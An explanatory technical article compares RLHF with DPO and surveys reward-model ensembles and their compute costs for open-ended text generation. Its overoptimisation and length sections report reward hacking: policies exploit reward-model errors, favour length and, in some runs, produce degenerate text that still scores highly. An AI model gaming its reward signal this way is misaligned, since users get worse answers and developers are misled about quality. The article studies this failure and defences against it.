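# Reward-model ensembles in RLHF, and RLHF compared with DPO, for open-ended text generation: quality and compute

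## How language models are trained on preferences: RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training follows. In RLHF, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the judgements and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model.

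DPO saves compute by leaving out the separate reward model, so it is commonly seen as the method for developers with little compute. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, recommend it for that reason, but in the same paragraph they call classic RLHF essential for open-ended tasks. These recommendations conflict for a developer who wants good open-ended text but has little compute. Some versions of RLHF also need more compute than others, including some that combine several reward models into an ensemble. Comparing these methods requires knowing what each one computes.

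### Why open-ended quality has to be learned from comparisons

Open-ended text generation is writing for which no single answer is correct, such as dialogue, summaries, advice and stories. People often ask language models for it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered short English queries that users had sent to GPT-4, which left 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 with a single valid answer. Requests for creative content made up 58% of the open-ended queries.

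When the task is a mathematics problem or a program, software can check the answer, and developers can reward the model for passing. Software can't check open-ended writing, such as a letter of condolence, in this way. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained against an answer checker stayed weak on open-ended requests, whatever the source of their training prompts. Models trained against a preference reward model improved, and they improved more when their training prompts were more open-ended. Their score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, was 34.3 with mathematics prompts and 61.2 with chat prompts.

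Older automatic measures of text quality also do badly. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a supervised model, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from their better models. They also explain that supervised fine-tuning falls short because its objective is to make the human-written text likely, which does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

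People's relative judgements of responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. Language models can also make useful comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small models compare their own short stories in pairs and pick the overall winner. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, scored the winners higher than single draws, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. RLHF and DPO therefore both use preference pairs, which consist of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one marked as preferred or "chosen" ($y_w$) and the other as "rejected" ($y_l$).

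### The reward model

To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring the first response to the second is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

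where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, a fact on which the derivation of DPO depends.

The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training lowers the loss

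$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the choices people actually made. A pair on which the chosen response leads by one point costs 0.31; if it trails by one point, the cost is 1.31. Stiennon and colleagues fitted their reward models to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen pairs by roughly 1.1%, doubling the model's size by roughly 1.8%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version came close to the accuracy of a single human.

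The Bradley–Terry model gives each open-ended response a single score, which can be a poor summary of people's preferences on matters of taste. If 60% of people prefer one poem to another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, whether everybody is nearly indifferent or two groups with settled tastes disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements per example and found frequent disagreement of this kind. Reward models and language-model judges tracked human ratings less well on those responses.

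### The KL-regularised objective and PPO

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model, now known as the policy, to score as high as possible. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was fitted to. RLHF therefore maximises the score minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

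Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

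A response is a string of discrete tokens, so we cannot differentiate this objective directly through sampling. The standard solution has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. When PPO is applied to text, each token is an action, which the policy chooses given the prompt and the text so far (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*).

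In each round of PPO, the policy first writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model then scores each finished response, and that score applies only at the last token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, take the score at the end-of-text token and give a fixed score of −1 to any response that never produces one. The penalty for drifting from the reference model applies to every token, as $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a typical response gets a small adjustment at each token and one large score at the end.

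Next comes the question of which tokens deserve the credit. A third network, the value model, estimates at each point in the response how much reward is still to come. Subtracting that estimate $V$ from the reward $G_t$ that actually followed gives the advantage,

$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t}),$$

which is positive where things turned out better than expected. (Implementations use a smoothed version, generalised advantage estimation.) The value model itself trains on the squared gap between $V$ and $G_t$, and usually starts life as a copy of the reward model.

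The update then makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits. Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio between the token's probability under the updated policy and under the policy that wrote the batch, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective any further. After the update, the policy generates a new batch of responses and the cycle repeats; Huang and colleagues ran it for a million responses. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from one batch to the next, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

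PPO uses four models. It updates the policy and the value model during training and keeps the reward model and the reference model frozen. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, value model and reward model of the same size, which gives an idea of how much memory PPO needs.

### GRPO and best-of-n

Of the four models, the value model is the easiest to do without. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but adds the KL penalty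 directly to the loss instead of to the token rewards.

GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because the comparison within the group is its only source of information, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. The method was first used in mathematics but has spread to open-ended writing. Motwani and colleagues train a story writer with a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Instead of a reward model, they use a frozen copy of the starting model to compare the stories in a group two at a time. A story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

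Best-of-n involves no policy training at all. The reference model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Even so, the procedure amounts to a new policy, and one can ask how far that policy lies from the reference model. The usual answer is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 0.64 for $n=4$, 3.2 for $n=64$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. Many papers state this as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Picking the best of many draws yields the good output almost every time, and the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, though the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely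 to turn up twice among the $n$ draws. Long open-ended answers generally meet that condition; one-word answers often do not.

The same paper bounds the win rate of best-of-n against a single draw from the reference model at $n/(n+1)$. Among $n+1$ independent draws, each is equally likely to score highest, so the highest-scoring draw is among the $n$ with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for $n=4$. This calculation uses the same reward model to pick the best draw and to judge the comparison, so the win rate may be different when people judge.

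### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

DPO starts from the KL-regularised objective above and solves it on paper. For any reward function $r$, define a policy that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reweighted probabilities over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra, the objective for a given prompt becomes

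$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, which a perfect run of RLHF would reach.

Knowing this formula does not help directly, since nobody can add up $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all possible texts to get $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

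$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is, up to a constant for each prompt, $\beta$ times its log-ratio: the logarithm of how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference model does. Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the model looks only at the difference, so the intractable term cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fitting it exactly as one would fit a reward model yields the DPO loss:

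$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of a response under the policy in training, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +3 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −2. The policy is then about 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response ($e^3$) and about a seventh as likely to produce the rejected one ($e^{-2}$). The margin is $0.1 \times (3 - (-2)) = 0.5$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. When training begins, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. When $\beta$ is small, large changes in probability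 produce only a modest margin, so the policy can drift further from the reference model.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by how wrong the policy's implied ranking is. In the example, the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$ (times $\beta$); it would be 0.62 if the policy ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

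Because the loss depends only on the margin, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. In practice, when Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on summaries, the implied rewards of both chosen and rejected responses generally fell.

DPO training needs two models, the policy and the reference model, and does not require generating text. The derivation shows that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but not that the two methods produce the same policy from a finite set of preference pairs.

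### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses sampled from the current policy. PPO and GRPO are inherently online. Standard DPO is offline. Its response pairs come from the supervised model, or often from other models, and stay the same throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* explains why this difference should matter more as training goes on. The policy initially resembles the model that generated the data but later diverges from it, so the fixed responses become less representative of the policy's current output.

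The distinction between online and offline training depends on where the responses come from, not on the loss. A developer can sample new pairs of responses from the current policy, have a reward model or a person label them, and train on them with the DPO loss. Xiao and colleagues describe a family of such iterative and online variants. Usage varies a little. Stiennon and colleagues call their collection of human labels offline because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, although their PPO runs sampled from the current policy throughout. RLHF normally samples new responses from the policy during training and scores them with a reward model trained on human judgements collected earlier.

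### Overoptimisation

RLHF tends to fail in that gap between new text and old judgements. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, is training past the point where a higher measured reward comes with worse true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

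In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one-billion-parameter models, the policy drifted very far from the reference model, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. These runs achieved higher penalised reward than the others, but the policy ran all its words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found, using human judges, that light optimisation improved summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse, and that eventually a higher reward predicted a lower human preference.

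Tracking this curve closely with human raters would take an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore built a simulation that many later experiments have copied. A large reward model, with six billion parameters, plays the part of human judgement; this is the "gold" reward model. It labels 100,000 pairs, the experimenters fit smaller "proxy" reward models to those labels, and they then optimise a policy against a proxy while watching the gold score. The proxy score keeps climbing. The gold score rises, peaks and falls. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score closely followed

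$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, the second at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies and more preference data raised the peak.

In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy. It only stopped the policy sooner, as ending the run early would have done, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The simulation is also limited because the gold model's labels always favour the response with the higher gold score, whereas people's labels are not perfectly consistent.

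### How quality is scored, and the problem of length

Researchers judge the finished models in three ways. They can ask people, which is the most direct method but also the most expensive, and the answers are still noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed only 73% of the time. They can use a gold reward model, which makes thousands of measurements practical, but only in a simulation. Or they can give both responses to a strong language model and ask which is better, as most current work does. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) lists AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench among the most popular benchmarks for open-ended instructions, and all three use a language model as the judge. Careful studies combine methods. Motwani and colleagues used three frontier models as judges on one benchmark, to avoid depending on the biases of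 any single one, and also asked people.

The usual result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate of 50% means the judge prefers each model equally often. Win rates depend on the opponent, so 70% against a weak starting model can't be compared directly with 55% against a strong competitor.

Length is the most persistent confounder, because longer answers tend to win comparisons and preference training tends to make answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between their largest preference-trained model and its supervised counterpart. After they controlled for length, people still preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without that control. Their reward model was also biased toward length. It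 scored summaries that had been edited to be both better and shorter above the originals in 62.6% of cases, while people preferred the edited versions in 76.4%.

A policy trained against a reward model that favours length will learn to write at length, and a judge with the same bias will then rate its outputs higher. Huang and colleagues found that win rates rose with summary length, but could not tell whether GPT-3.5 favours longer text or longer summaries are better. Both may be true, since a longer summary can cover more. They therefore compared models at equal lengths. Ivison and colleagues use the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts the win rate for length statistically.

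The bias also varies between models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and related methods, found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. An uncorrected win rate between two training methods can therefore change with model size or $\beta$, even if neither method produces better text.

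## How an ensemble of reward models is built, combined and made cheaper

During RLHF, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. With a single reward model, developers can't tell from the scores alone which high scores are mistaken. A reward-model ensemble scores each response with several reward models, called members, and combines their scores into one. If only one member overrates a response, the combined score can be lower than that member's score. This helps only to the extent that the members make different mistakes, so developers need a way to make them differ.

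### Where the differences between members come from

Varying the random seed in fine-tuning takes the least compute of any way to make ensemble members differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, training every member from the same pre-trained model on the same preference pairs. The seed changed only the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. They usually used five members. Performance rose noticeably from three members to four, but in most cases hardly at all from four to five.

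Developers can also give each member different data. In the classic method, the bootstrap, each member trains on pairs drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the original pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, lists two earlier studies that did this. Coste and colleagues chose not to, because models trained on less data do worse. But the loss may be small. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the data, and at that rate, losing 37% of the pairs would lower accuracy by about 0.7%.

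Members that start from the same pre-trained model also tend to inherit the same errors. To measure this effect in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

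The reward models agreed much less when picking one summary from many. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models from the same pre-trained copy ranked the same summary highest 57% of the time, compared with 40% for models from different copies and about 6% expected by chance. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above the average summary. Other models from the same copy scored those picks with 89% of that gain, and models from different copies with 76%. Models from the same copy therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate that models from different copies did.

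Few developers can afford to pre-train several language models for an ensemble, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pre-trained copies. A more practical route is to build the members on different published base models, which are already pre-trained and differ in architecture and training text as well as seed. However, these members share no weights, and all the lower-compute designs described below need a common starting model.

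None of these methods removes an error that comes from the preference data. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, every member will learn to favour length, whatever its seed or base model.

### Rules for combining the scores

An ensemble combines its members' scores for a response, $r_1,\dots,r_k$, into a single number for best-of-n or PPO to maximise. Five common rules use the mean $\mu$, the median, the minimum, the mean minus a multiple of the variance $s^2$, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation $s$. Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimisation" and the variance rule "uncertainty-weighted optimisation".

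Suppose five members score three responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. Response B is worse, and four members score it 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, but the fifth has a flaw that leads it to give 5.0. Response C is also bad, but all five members share a flaw that leads them to score it 2.0.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
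| Median | middle score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Mean minus weighted variance | $\mu - 0.5\,s^2$ | 0.99 | −0.61 | 2.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\mu - s$ | 0.86 | −0.70 | 2.00 |

The mean puts B ahead of A because it includes one-fifth of any member's error. If the error is large enough, training against the mean will still push the policy towards B. The other four rules put A ahead. The minimum gives the strongest protection, since a response scores highly only if every member scores it highly. The median is reliable as long as most members are right. The variance rule needs a weight, which Coste and colleagues set at 0.5 for best-of-n. Any weight above 0.06 would put A first here, and Coste and colleagues also found that most reasonable values worked.

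Taking the minimum can penalise good responses. If four members correctly score a response at 2.0 and the fifth wrongly gives it 0, the minimum is 0, and the response ranks below A. A policy trained on the minimum will learn to avoid such responses, even though most of the ensemble rates them well. Researchers disagree about which rule works best. Coste and colleagues found that the mean could still be over-optimised when the labels were noisy, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was worse overall.

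None of the five rules helps with response C, because every member scores it 2.0, so the variance is zero and each rule returns 2.0. Adding members would help only if the new ones did not share the blind spot. Eisenstein and colleagues show a case from practice, in which every member of the ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that does not answer the user's question.

### Putting the members on a common scale

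The table assumes that a score of 1.0 means the same thing from every ensemble member. Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this, because its loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Each member can therefore add a different constant to its scores for a prompt.

Suppose the fifth member's scores for this prompt all come out ten points lower, at −9.2 for A and −5.0 for B. It still scores B 4.2 points above A, but it now gives the lowest score for every response, so the minimum depends only on this faulty member and picks B. The variance rule also switches to B, which scores −3.01 to A's −9.41. The median's choice doesn't change here, but it could with other shifts. If two of the other members scored 20 points higher and the remaining two scored 20 points lower, the median would always be the fifth member's score. Of these rules, only the mean always keeps the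 same ranking, because adding a constant to one member's scores moves the average for every response to the prompt by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2\big], \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

The original loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the same for scores of 11 and 10 as for scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The new term adds 4.41 in the first case and nothing in the second. Training therefore pulls each member's scores towards an average of zero, and a small $\eta$ does this with little effect on the gaps between scores. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Without it, the members can appear to disagree about a response when their scores differ only by a constant. Reward models trained on labels for single responses,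 such as whether a summary is factual, do not have this problem.

### Several scoring heads on one model

A full ensemble multiplies the size of the reward model by the number of members. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares this with an ensemble that shares one transformer. If the transformer has $M$ parameters and the layer that turns its output into a score has $L$, then $k$ separate reward models have $k(M+L)$ parameters, while one transformer with $k$ scoring layers, or linear heads, has only $M+kL$. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, a head has about 4,000 parameters, so two extra heads add about 8,000 parameters, while two extra reward models would add about 14 billion. Scoring also takes little extra compute, because a single pass through the transformer serves every head.

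Sharing features between heads saves compute but makes the ensemble less diverse. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same features, so if those features do not distinguish a padded answer from a thorough one, no head can.

Even so, heads did well in a test by Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They used PPO to train a policy with 1.3 billion parameters against a single reward model, three separate ones, and one model with three heads. They then scored the results with a larger gold reward model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The model with three heads, using the lowest of its three scores as the reward, reached a gold score similar to that of the three separate models. It was also quicker to train, because it needed one pass through the preference data instead of nine (three for each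 separate model).

This shows that heads can match an ensemble whose members all come from the same pre-trained model, but not whether they can match one whose members were pre-trained differently. The prompts were mostly questions with definite answers, so the experiment only partly tests open-ended writing. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three heads, citing Coste and colleagues as having found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but that study reported a noticeable gain from the fourth.

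### A separate adapter for each member

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member alter the transformer slightly. It freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, $W$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 131,000, less than 1% as many. An ensemble then needs one shared transformer, plus a small adapter and a head for each member.

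This saves much more memory than computation. An adapter changes the transformer's activations, so each member generally needs its own pass to score a response, as it would in a full ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues compared the designs on general instructions, using a seven-billion-parameter model and averaging the rewards of three members. Adapters alone performed badly because the transformer had not been trained to predict rewards. The team therefore trained the whole transformer with three heads on one set of preference pairs, then trained a separate adapter and head for each member on another set. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline, and all three kinds of ensemble had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n, with 50 to 200 samples, the adapters and the three separate models did best. In PPO, the adapters beat the heads, but the team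 could not test three separate models because PPO would have required loading them all at once.

Adapters had only a small lead over linear heads on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The policy trained with adapters averaged 4.35 out of 10 and the one trained with heads 4.20, with errors of 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap is too small to establish which design is better. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean gave results similar to using the mean alone.

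Ensembles of adapters can also lack diversity, because LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero. The adapters therefore change nothing at first, and all members begin with the same transformer. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapters stayed too similar to give a useful measure of uncertainty, so they added a loss term that makes the adapters differ more.

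The term is computed from the $A$ matrices of all the members, stacked on top of one another. If the members are identical, the stack has no more independent rows than a single member, but if they are all different it can have $k$ times as many. The number of independent rows, or rank, is hard to optimise directly, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values. They divide it by the stack's overall size (its Frobenius norm) so that training cannot raise the ratio just by making the weights bigger. For two members with one row each, of equal length, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

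With five members on Llama2-7B, this raised accuracy on pairs of helpful replies from 71.0% to 72.0%, compared with 68.5% for a single reward model with all its weights trained. On a model with about 330 million parameters, the term made no difference to accuracy. The term had a clearer effect on uncertainty. As PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, the spread among the diversified adapters rose gradually throughout, while the spread among ordinary adapters rose sharply early on and so could not separate good new responses from over-optimised ones.

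Making the members more varied did not prevent overoptimisation by itself. When Zhai and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score of the diversified ensemble, the gold score still fell after a point. It stopped falling when they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The ensemble was the same in both runs, so the improvement came from penalising disagreement among the members. They warn that the penalty can steer the policy away from good but unusual responses, and that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time. The adapters and heads made up 1.25% of the parameters of the Llama model.

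### Averaging the members' weights

Heads and adapters still produce several scores for each response. Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead fine-tune several complete reward models and average their weights, parameter by parameter, into one model. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the members' weights and $\bar\theta$ is their average, then

$$r(x,y;\bar\theta) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y;\theta_i)$$

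as long as the members lie close enough together for the score to change almost in a straight line between them. The members' deviations from $\bar\theta$ add up to zero, so to a first approximation their effects on the score cancel, and one model gives roughly the mean of the whole ensemble.

Averaging weights works only for some sets of networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units. *WARM* (2024) relies on the observation that the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can usually be linearly interpolated without a loss of quality. The method therefore excludes members with different pre-training, which are the most diverse kind.

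Training takes as long as it does for a full ensemble, but afterwards there is only one model to store and run. In experiments on summaries, a policy trained against the averaged model had a win rate of 79.4% over a policy trained against a single reward model. That result doesn't show an advantage over an ordinary ensemble. Averaging the weights also discards the disagreement between members. With only one score, a developer can't use the minimum, median or variance, and so loses the cautious rules. What remains is close to the mean, which in the worked example put response B ahead of A.

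### Merging a mixture of experts

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train one reward model containing several "experts" instead of training complete reward models separately. They start from a fine-tuned language model and copy its feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters, into eight experts. One expert processes every token, and a small network called a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training this mixture on preference pairs, they merge the experts into one ordinary layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The expert that processes every token has a weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets how the other seven divide the remaining 0.25.

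They measured the savings with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch, relative to a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | about 1 hour | 1.00 |
| Four-member ensemble | about 4 hours | 4.04 |
| Mixture before merging | about 1.5 hours | 2.39 |
| Mixture after merging | about 2 hours | 1.00 |

The ensemble's scoring time comes from running all four members on one GPU. Running them in parallel on several GPUs would shorten the wait, but the total computation would be the same.

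Fu and Xue then trained policies with PPO and used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. With six experts active during training, the policy trained with the merged reward model won 36.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model, lost 21.3% and tied the rest. It won 22.0% and lost 17.6% against a policy trained with the mean of a four-member ensemble, and won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against one trained with the minimum. With four active experts, however, the merged model's policy won 11.8% and lost 17.1% against the mean ensemble's. Whether the merged model beats the mean ensemble therefore depends on the number of active experts, which a developer would have to choose in advance.

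The reward models in this study were also weak. On pairs of helpful replies, the single TinyLlama reward model chose the right one 44.6% of the time, which is below chance. The ensembles reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. Ensembling and merging may improve a good reward model much less.

The experts start as exact copies, train together on the same data and share every other part of the transformer. Merging then removes any disagreement that has developed between them. This may remove something useful, because with six active experts the merged model's gold score peaked and then declined, while the unmerged mixture's generally kept rising.

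### How reliable the uncertainty estimates are

The cautious rules are useful only if members disagree more when they are more likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tests this without training any policies. It compares four ways to produce both a reward score and an estimate of its uncertainty. Two are ensembles, one with 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model and the other with eight LoRA adapters. The third trains a model with DPO, reads rewards from its log-ratios, and measures how much they vary when it randomly switches off parts of the final layer. The fourth uses a single linear head and calculates from the training data how uncertain the head's weights are. Its uncertainty estimate grows when a response has features unlike those in the training pairs, so it does not need several members.

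The comparison covers accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, people prefer a response about 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. The study also turns each score into a range, which for the 20 heads is the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, and counts a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two responses do not overlap. In the worked example, B's range is so wide that it overlaps A's, so the choice between them would not count as confident. C's range is the single point 2.0, well above A's, so the ensemble's incorrect preference for C over A would count as confident.

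To rank the methods, the study combines these counts into

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F+0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of those that were confident. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right, 400 of them confidently, and 300 wrong, 60 of them confidently. Its score is $0.53 - 0.14 = 0.39$. Confident mistakes lower the score, so an ensemble whose members all share the same errors does badly.

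The researchers trained the methods on three preference datasets, with between 62,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The base models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers used the adapters and the DPO method only with models of up to 4 billion because these methods needed more computation. Some of the base models were general Qwen 3 language models, and others were Qwen 3 models already trained to predict rewards on about 26 million preference pairs.

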